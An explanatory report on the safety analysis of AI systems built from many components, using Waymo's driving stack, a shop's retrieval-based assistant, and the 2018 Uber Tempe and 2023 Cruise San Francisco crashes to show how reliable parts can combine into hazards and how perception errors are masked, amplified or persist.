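# Safety analysis of AI systems built from interacting components

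## What a deployed AI system is made of

Most AI that people use day to day runs as part of a larger system. A neural network turns camera images into a list of nearby cars, or a question into a paragraph of text. Other parts, such as sensors, databases, ordinary software, other networks and people, supply its inputs and act on its outputs. Analysing the safety of such a system means finding out how the whole system could cause harm, how likely that is and what would prevent it. This work combines two disciplines that developed separately. Safety engineers have long studied aircraft, railways and chemical plants as whole systems, while machine-learning researchers mostly test one trained network at a time on a fixed set of examples. Together, a driverless taxi and a shop's customer-service assistant contain most of the kinds of parts that a safety analysis has to cover.

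### A driverless car

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has published a fair amount about their design. Engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Suppose one of these cars is approaching a parked van from behind, and a cyclist is about to ride out around the van.

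Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones (Waymo, 2024). A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the van, and of the bicycle once it comes into view. Cameras capture colour and lettering, so the system needs them to read traffic lights and signs. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain and fog. When conditions limit a camera's view, Waymo relies on lidar and radar to compensate (Waymo, 2026).

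Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects. Detection picks the cyclist out of a single moment's data and assigns a class, a position and a size. Tracking links that detection to earlier ones to estimate the cyclist's speed and heading. Other software locates the car by matching live sensor data against a stored map on which Waymo has already recorded lane markings, kerbs, stop signs and crossings. A prediction model then produces several possible paths for each tracked object. For example, the cyclist could swing wide of the van or brake behind it. Planning software uses the map, the objects and the predicted paths to select a trajectory and speed for the car. Control software converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The car's movement changes what the sensors record next, and the cycle repeats.

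Two more parts can affect the outcome: a separate onboard layer and, sometimes, a person. The onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The person provides remote assistance, which is information or advice from someone elsewhere who does not steer, and the software can reject it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car's software sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera feeds and indicates which lane the cones close. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who supplies the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Whether or not this counts as driving, the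 car may act on the person's answer, so an analysis that left the person out would miss one of the system's inputs.

The stages are harder to separate in current vehicles than in theory. Developers once used separate networks to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and Waymo has since merged such modules into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Some developers go further and train a single network to turn camera pixels into steering commands.

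### An assistant that retrieves documents

The second system is a shop's text-based assistant. A customer asks it whether she can return shoes she bought five weeks ago. The training data for the assistant's language model does not include her order and may not include the shop's returns policy. The shop's developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

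Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. Ahead of time, software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. When the customer's question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too. A retriever then scores every chunk *d* against the question *q* by cosine similarity,

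cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

which comes close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and it passes on the *k* highest-scoring chunks. The score measures closeness of subject. It carries no information about whether a chunk is true or still in force.

Ordinary software now combines the retrieved chunks, the customer's question and a system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) into the model's input. The model may output an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments. Here, the tool call is an order lookup with the customer's order number. The surrounding software runs the lookup, appends the purchase date to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply, for example that the policy allows 30 days and the purchase was 35 days ago. If the developers have also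 connected a refund tool, the model's output can cause the software to issue a refund.

Deployed assistants often leave the model less freedom than this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the developers of an assistant that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The model looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, in an order the developers fixed.

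### Terms for the parts and for what goes wrong

A *model* is a trained function, such as a neural network, that maps inputs to outputs. The cyclist detector and the shop's language model are both models. A *component* is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and specification. It can be a model, a database, ordinary software, hardware or a person in a defined role, like the remote worker looking at the cones. An *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, together with the format and meaning that both components rely on. If tracking software reports the cyclist's speed in metres per second, the prediction model must be built to take speeds in metres per second.

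*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *compound AI system* for a system that does its task through several interacting components, at least one of them an AI model. The components it lists are repeated model calls, retrievers and external tools. For safety purposes, it makes sense to add sensors and people, since a remote worker's error about which lane to use can matter as much as the same error in a map.

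Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards, which everyday speech blurs together. A *fault* is a defect in a component, such as a crack in a lidar's window. A *failure* occurs when a component or system stops doing what its specification requires, for instance when the crack stops the lidar from returning readings from the car's left side. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with certain conditions around it, leads to harm. The car is in a hazardous state if it is moving into the lane on its left without readings from that side from any sensor. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on whether another road user is in that lane.

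*Reliability* is the probability that a component or system meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues use nearly the same definition, taken from a 1990 IEEE standard. An order-lookup tool with a reliability of 0.999 over a day of normal traffic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that day. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a system can be unsafe even when it meets its specification. For example, a driving system could always keep the following distance its designers specified for dry asphalt and still be dangerous on ice.

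The designers may not have meant the car to drive on ice. The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work are called its *operational design domain*. A taxi's domain might be mapped city streets in any weather short of snow. Excluding snow only helps if something keeps the car off the road when snow begins, and the safety analysis then has to examine that component too.

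### Why developers combine components

Every added component brings another interface that can go wrong, so developers need a reason to add one. Zaharia and colleagues offer four.

Some improvements cost less to achieve through system design than through more training. In one hypothetical example, the best language model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that draws many attempts from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this method, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtering them.

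This is probably the least durable of the four, because developers keep moving what works in a system into the model itself. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) collects cases of this. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both and beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Users first got language models to reason step by step by prompting them, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it. Waymo made a similar change by merging perception modules.

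Better training does much less to remove the need for current information, because a model learns from a fixed body of data and the shop's orders change by the minute. Training also exposes a model to its entire dataset, so a developer who wants each user to get answers only from files they may open has to put the access check outside the model.

Of the reasons to build an AI system from several components, control is the most closely related to safety. Zaharia and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to guarantee through training that a model will avoid a given behaviour, whereas a filter can block some of the outputs that show it. Waymo makes a similar case for a trajectory checker, arguing that engineers have difficulty understanding how a single network that turns pixels into steering reaches a decision. But Waymo's checker is itself partly AI, so some of the same difficulty applies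 to it.

Applications also have different limits on cost and response time. An inline code suggestion has to be cheap and fast, while a person who needs a correct legal opinion would gladly pay dollars instead of cents for it. In a self-driving car, time is the main constraint. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so it pairs one with a faster perception network.

Pan and colleagues also found that developers tune prompts and tests to the behavior of one particular model, and that these then break with a newer model. Some teams therefore end up running the old model alongside the new one.

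### How common such systems are

Published figures mostly count models per company rather than components per application, and a company can run two models in separate products that never exchange data. In Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), 78% of customer companies were using two or more families of language model by October 2025. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, found that over three-quarters of organisations used multiple models and 57% had agents in production (systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools). Both firms sell software for building such systems, and 63% of LangChain's respondents worked in technology.

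Pan and colleagues address the question more directly because they asked about individual deployed systems. Of those systems, 59% used several models, but only 22 respondents answered that item. In 16 of their 20 case studies, the system followed a structured workflow that developers had laid out beforehand. They caution against treating these figures as estimates of how common such designs are. In a 2025 survey on the website of the investment firm Amplify Partners, 70% of respondents said they used retrieval in some form.

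Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers up to March 2026, gives a more modest picture based on actual traffic. More than 70% of the organisations used three or more models, yet 59% of requests to agent applications made a single service call and only 18% made three or more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of McKinsey's respondents from large organisations, and 22% from smaller ones, were scaling up AI agents, compared with 47% of all respondents for chatbots, but it does not break down what either is built from. Overall, retrieval and a mix of models seem to be ordinary practice among firms that build with language models, while long chains of calls still seem to be the exception.

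### One component or several?

Even a single call to a language model can include much more than the user's message. Datadog estimates that system prompts made up 69% of the text that its customers sent to language models. The number of components may therefore not be obvious in a simple system, such as a chatbot with a system prompt and a filter that screens its replies.

Published definitions tend to treat a deployed AI system as several components. Zaharia and colleagues cite a chatbot with a content filter as an example of a compound system. Schiestle and Imbrie assign any data transformation that the model did not learn in training to another component, so a prompt added from outside is enough to make the system compound. Chen and colleagues also list prompt engineering among the components.

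For safety analysis a more useful test is whether someone can write a specification for the part and check the part against it. The filter passes easily. It takes a draft reply and returns "pass" or "block". A developer can require it to block every draft that contains a payment-card number, collect a few thousand drafts with known answers and count its mistakes, all without running the chatbot. (That does not settle how the two behave together. Zaharia and colleagues note that pairing a chatbot with a filter can create security risks that the model alone did not have.)

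The system prompt does not count as a component on its own, because it is a fixed text with no input. Whether the assistant ever promises a refund, for example, depends on the model and the prompt together, so a developer who wants to rule that out has to test them together. Datadog observes that the same prompt can produce different results with different models, as one would expect if the prompt had no behaviour of its own. The model and its system prompt are therefore best treated as one component and the filter as a second. Code that inserts today's date or the retrieved chunks into the prompt would be a third, since a tester can check whether the date is right.

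The number of components also depends on who is analysing the system. The chatbot's supplier can test two components, the part that drafts replies and the filter. A shop that rents the chatbot may receive only the filtered reply. Without the drafts, the shop cannot measure what the filter misses, so it has to treat the whole package as one component.

It can also be unclear whether a large network is one model or a compound system. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gate activates only some sub-networks for each input. Schiestle and Imbrie count this as one model if the gate and the experts learned together, and as a compound system if a separate gate chooses among separately trained models. Training history and testability usually give the same answer, but they can conflict in Waymo's car. Waymo can train its driving model end to end, which suggests a single model by the training criterion.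 But the model's parts exchange explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which an engineer can compare with what was on the street. They also exchange embeddings, vectors whose individual numbers have no agreed meaning that a tester could check. Waymo keeps the embeddings because they carry more information, and the explicit lists partly because they allow validation while the car is driving.

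## How a system causes harm when no component reports a fault

Engineers can measure a part's reliability, which is how often it meets its specification. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that a system made of highly reliable parts can still be unsafe. Her argument predates today's AI systems, but two crashes of automated cars, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, are good tests of it because second-by-second accounts of both are public.

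### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson starts from the point that failure is always relative to a specification. If a driver brakes too late to avoid hitting the car in front, the brakes haven't failed. They slowed the car as designed, but stopping in time would have required more braking power than they were designed to provide. Reliability measures how rarely a part fails, so it is also relative to a specification.

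Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. This is stricter than "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but both definitions concern what happens to the people and things around the system. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but it is much more likely to hurt someone in the mall.

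Her next premise is that components can all meet their specifications and still produce a hazardous state together. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during descent generated spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

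Reliability and safety differ even for a whole system, though one could argue that they coincide there because the lander as a whole failed to carry out its mission. Leveson's counterexample is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. The plant is reliable because it fulfils its mission of making chemicals, but it is unsafe because it violates a constraint on how it may do so, which is to keep toxins away from bystanders. A record of steady production does not show whether the plant respects that constraint.

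A system can also be unreliable but safe, if its designers arrange for failures to leave it in a harmless state. For example, if a railway signal shows red whenever its circuit breaks, weekly breaks would delay passengers but would not send a train onto occupied track. Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it does so at a higher pressure, which can cause more damage.

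Leveson concludes that engineers should look for hazards and prevent them, instead of looking only for failures. Her logic is hard to fault, because one reliable but unsafe system is enough to refute the rule that reliable systems are safe. Her evidence on how often accidents happen this way is weaker. She reports that virtually every accident she has studied involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had ruled the accident out. This is her own account of forty years of reading accident reports, which don't cover systems that avoided accidents because their parts were reliable.

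Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for classifiers.) A model's results on tests of accuracy, fairness or robustness are properties of a component. Kroll and colleagues consider good results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They say this also holds when one large model performs most of the system's functions, since treating it as a single part only hides the many inputs and human decisions that went into it.

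Leveson calls the loss of the lander a component interaction accident. This report uses the term *interaction failure* for a hazardous outcome caused by how components' outputs combine, not by the breakdown of any one component. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the same phrase differently, for trouble between a user and an AI agent, such as a user being unable to stop or undo what the agent does.

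### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The ADS reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

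| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
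| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The problem was how the software predicted the woman's path, not late detection, since radar detected her when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a goal, which depended on the object's label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, because the designers had not provided for jaywalking. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

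Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. At 2.5 seconds, for example, it had only a tenth of a second of history for its new "bicycle". A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time, which is little to judge a direction from. The software predicted that the bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane.

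At 1.5 seconds the software treated her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber's designers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and computed another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

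After the one-second delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Under these rules, the system would almost never brake hard. It treated a situation as an emergency only if braking within the limits would not prevent a collision, and during the delay the car would get about 19 metres closer. Braking within the limits could then be enough only if the danger had eased, perhaps because the other road user had moved away. In Tempe the danger had not eased. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

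The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in physical tests by the British firm Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either missed a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

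That left the operator, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. A person in a defined role counts as a component, so one component did fail in Tempe, although no software could have reported it. The crash was therefore not a pure interaction failure by Leveson's strict definition.

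Still, Uber had good reason to expect such a lapse. People are poor at supervising automation, and they get worse as it fails less often. In the eleven months up to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and about five months before the crash it had cut each car's crew from two to one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the crash as a case in which designers and operators needed to keep their mental models of the system aligned. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which draws on later reporting, the operator believed that an automatic braking system was active when Uber had disabled it. However, the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the automated driving system as a factor.

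### When the car had to start braking

How late was the emergency recognised? The following sum is the author's calculation, not the NTSB's. At 44 mph the car was travelling at 19.7 m/s. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its full 7 m/s². During that time it would have lost

½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s

and covered

19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.3 metres.

Stopping from the remaining 14.8 m/s at full braking takes a further 14.8²/(2 × 7) ≈ 15.6 metres. The total is about 41 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. To stop short of the woman within its own limits, the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Its current prediction at that moment, made at 2.5 seconds, still had her travelling along the next lane. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but for the time the car would take to come to rest at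 0.92 g, the hardest braking the road surface allowed.)

The car did not have to stop completely to avoid the pedestrian, because she was still walking. In most of Volvo's simulated runs, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and slowed enough for her to get clear. But Volvo's system was not bound by Uber's braking limits. If Uber's system had skipped the one-second delay and braked at 1.2 seconds within those limits, a similar calculation gives an impact speed of about 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. The delay therefore made the crash worse, but removing the delay would probably not have prevented the crash. The system lost most of the time earlier, while it was predicting that she would stay out of the car's path.

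Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. In this calculation, the higher limit would shorten the stopping distance to about 31 metres and move the latest starting point to 1.6 seconds, when the software was still placing her in the next lane.

### San Francisco, 2023

The second crash involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars, with nobody on board, was driving through an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what followed from a law firm's report and a technical analysis, both commissioned by Cruise. He advises readers to assume that both put Cruise in the best possible light.

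The car began tracking the pedestrian only intermittently about two seconds before it hit her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but it sent its braking command half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

So far the sequence resembles Tempe, where the software also detected a pedestrian but failed to anticipate her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that recognised collisions and then selected a response. Based on factors including the severity and location of the impact, the car would either stay put or pull over out of traffic. The subsystem mistook this frontal impact for a side impact, partly because the pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its lidar, and it selected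 the pull-over response. The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

In this case, one component did produce a wrong output. Cruise recalled the software of 950 driverless cars and developed an update to the subsystem, but when it filed the recall report, it had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet. Cruise said that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update. That claim warrants some caution because Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about this crash that omitted the dragging, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, closed its own investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise no longer had any cars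 on public roads, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

Yet the technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure in this crash either. Koopman attributes this to a narrow definition of failure, which includes defects in how engineers built a part but not the limits of a part that works as built. A classifier that mislabels an unusual impact has not broken down, so it will pass its self-checks before and after the error.

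Other components contributed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it started moving to reach that lane. Remote assistance staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over.

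### Is "interaction failure" only a new name?

A sceptic could explain both crashes without the term, as the result of ordinary defects, and argue that talk of interactions only makes those defects sound mysterious. On this view, Uber's software discarded useful history because somebody wrote a bad requirement, it could not recognise a woman with a bicycle because its classifier was weak, and Cruise's collision detector was weak too.

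Some established definitions support the sceptic. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count it as a service failure when a system departs from its intended function because the specification described that function inadequately. By that standard, the Mars lander's software did fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts a definition tied to required functions and specified limits. Writing on a safety mailing list, in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015), the engineer Bertrand Ricque said the issue is "failure versus what", meaning the specification or the behaviour people expected. The sceptic's best evidence comes from Leveson herself, who in her column traces virtually all accidents involving software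 to unsafe requirements and says she has never seen one that came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

So part of the dispute is about terminology, and the sceptic's terms are acceptable. A practical disagreement remains over whether an engineer could find the defect by examining one component and its specification. In Tempe, such an examination could have found some of the defects. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, but its prediction software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block. Anyone comparing that software's specification with an ordinary city street could have noticed the gap.

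The harm done by the rule about tracking history depends on how often the classifier changes an object's label. Frequent label changes do little harm if the prediction software keeps the object's past positions. The braking limits would have mattered less with earlier predictions or an attentive operator. A reviewer who saw only one of these specifications would have had no clear reason to reject it. The requirement is bad, but a reviewer would need to know about the other components to see why.

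The "weak classifier" explanation is also partly right. If the system had labelled the woman a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, it might have predicted her crossing from her velocity. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had also changed the history rule and the treatment of jaywalkers by then, so we can't tell from the simulation whether better classification alone would have been enough. The NTSB held that a system in development will make such errors and that Uber should have planned for them.

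Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe a way to find by experiment which component caused a violation. They use the Tempe crash to show why the record alone is not enough. The predicted path was wrong, but the error could have originated in the prediction component or in the labels it received, and the planning software may also have been unready for jaywalkers. Their tool reruns a simulated crash with one component's output replaced by an idealised version. If the violation disappears, that component caused it. On a benchmark of real bugs from open-source driving software, the tool identified the responsible component every time.

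This procedure is the most serious challenge to the idea of interaction failure, because it gives a repeatable way to trace a failure to a component. But every case in the benchmark started from a bug, and the further tests used faults that the researchers had injected, so there was always a faulty component to find. In Tempe, a perfect classifier might have prevented the crash, and a perfect path predictor almost certainly would have. If replacing either one prevents the collision, the procedure identifies both as responsible, and the engineers still have to decide which component should tolerate the other's errors.

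The sceptic has a stronger case in San Francisco, because the collision detector gave a wrong answer and engineers could in principle have found the weakness by testing it on impacts whose direction was known. They would have needed very unusual examples, though. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The error also caused harm only because the car acted on it at once, with no further check. Koopman suggests that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. Staff who had seen the video could then have kept the car still, even if the detector had made the same error.

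## How errors pass from perception to decision

The consequences of an error depend on the components that receive it, as with Cruise's collision detector. A list of component accuracies does not show this dependence.

### Five components that are each right 99% of the time

Suppose a driving system has five components in a row (a detector, a tracker, a prediction model, a planner and a controller), and each gives a wrong output in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, all five are right in 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of cases.

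Without independence there is only a range. Imagine 100 cases, with each component wrong on exactly one of them. If the five components go wrong on five different cases, 95 cases are free of errors. If they all go wrong on the same case, 99 are. In general,

max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ,

where *p*ᵢ is the error rate of component *i*. Here the chance of at least one error lies between 1% and 5%, so the chance of none lies between 95% and 99%. Errors in a real chain probably overlap a good deal, because a dark, wet street is hard for several components at once and because a wrong output from one gives the next a bad input.

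How the developers measured the 1% also matters. If they tested each component only on cases where every earlier component was right, multiplying the five success rates gives the exact chance of no error, without assuming independence. But they would not know what happens after the first error in the other 4.9% of cases, when later components work from a wrong input. That gap may or may not be serious. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), making the driving software more likely to fail after a perception failure had little effect on safety, because perception failures were rare. The extra risk arises only when perception and the driving software both mishandle the same hazard.

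None of these percentages is a probability of harm. To get one, an analyst would need

P(harm) = Σ P(*e*) × P(harm | *e*),

where the sum runs over every pattern of errors *e*, including the pattern with no errors, since a system can cause harm while every component meets its specification. Leave that last pattern aside and suppose that something goes wrong in 4.9% of cases. If one in a thousand of those cases ends in harm, the overall rate is about 5 in 100,000. If one in ten does, it is about 5 in 1,000. The component accuracies are the same in both systems.

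### Masking and amplification

An error is *masked* when a later component produces the same action as it would have without the error. *Amplification* is the opposite: a small error upstream causes a large change in what the car does. *Persistence* means that an error lasts over many cycles of the system instead of one. (*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, similarly records whether later components damp, preserve or amplify an error.)

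Many perception errors are masked because the object is far from the car. *The missing link* (2021) points out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but benign when it is far away. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated the severity of perception errors without using a planner. For each missed object, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it, and for each phantom object, the total speed the car would have lost by braking for it. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The share depends on the thresholds they chose, and they don't offer the method as a substitute for driving tests.

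Masking also depends on what else the detector has found. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a braking controller that calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in the car's path, then acts on the largest value. Below 1 m/s² the car carries on, from 1 m/s² it slows down, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a deceleration of *v*²/2*d* to stop short of a stationary object at distance *d*. At 10 m/s, a stopped car 30 metres ahead requires 1.7 m/s². If the detector misses that car on an otherwise empty road, the controller carries on when it should slow down. But if the detector has found a stopped van 20 metres ahead, which requires 2.5 m/s², the controller slows down despite the miss.

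Judging errors one at a time is risky because errors that are harmless alone can be harmful together. When two objects each call for hard braking, missing one is harmless because the vehicle still brakes for the other, but if it misses both, it won't brake hard when it needs to.

Pham Cong and colleagues ran the same detector on images measuring 320 and 960 pixels on the long side. The controller chose the same action at both resolutions on 92.7%, 85.3% and 78.8% of frames in three driving datasets. Many frames need no braking, which makes agreement easier. When the researchers gave the low-resolution version a better method for estimating distances and closing speeds, agreement rose to 96.5%, 94.7% and 91.4%, although the detector received no more pixels. So most of the disagreements came from misjudging objects that the detector had found, or could have found, at low resolution.

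In the same experiments, shifting the high-resolution images by a single pixel changed the action on about 1% of frames, which is a clear case of amplification. A controller with thresholds sometimes amplifies small changes in this way, because an estimate that moves from 0.99 to 1.01 m/s² switches the car from carrying on to slowing down.

The danger of a perception error also depends on when it occurs and whether it hides a real object or adds a false one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) simulated 18,356 attempts by a car to cross an intersection without traffic lights as five other cars approached from the side. In about half of the runs, it altered the information passing from perception to control. The car crashed in roughly 1% of the unaltered runs. Hiding a real car multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and adding a phantom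 car multiplied them by 2.2.

The effects of specific errors varied widely around those averages. Hiding or faking the first car in the stream of traffic multiplied the odds by 6.1, while doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such asymmetries to the layout and traffic of the one intersection they studied. An error that happened to protect the car there could cause a crash if the traffic were spaced differently.

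The average closest distance to another car fell by 1.6 metres when the injected error had only a 1% chance of occurring, which seems odd because it fell by only slightly more at 50%. The altered runs may have differed from the unaltered ones in some way besides the injected error. The collision figures look sounder, with no significant change at 1% or 5% and the odds of a collision 8.5 times higher at 50%.

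### Errors that last

Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses a particular car in 5% of frames. A single miss hardly matters, since the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. Ten misses in a row leave the system without a detection for a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres.

If frames are independent, the probability that ten given frames are all misses is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. But consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. Whatever made the detector miss the car, such as glare or an unusual paint colour, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose instead that a miss is followed by another miss 95% of the time. The probability of ten in a row is now

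0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. The detector still misses 5% of frames overall, provided that a miss follows a successful detection only 0.26% of the time. For a car that stayed in view continuously, the independent detector would have a gap of a second or more about once in 34,000 years. The other detector would have one about 57 times an hour. A test that reports only the share of frames missed would give both detectors the same score.

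A tracker can mask short gaps in detection by storing where an object was, but it protects the car poorly against long runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a 2025 example in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car. With the 95% figure above, a detector that has just missed an object in nine straight frames has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing it in the next five.

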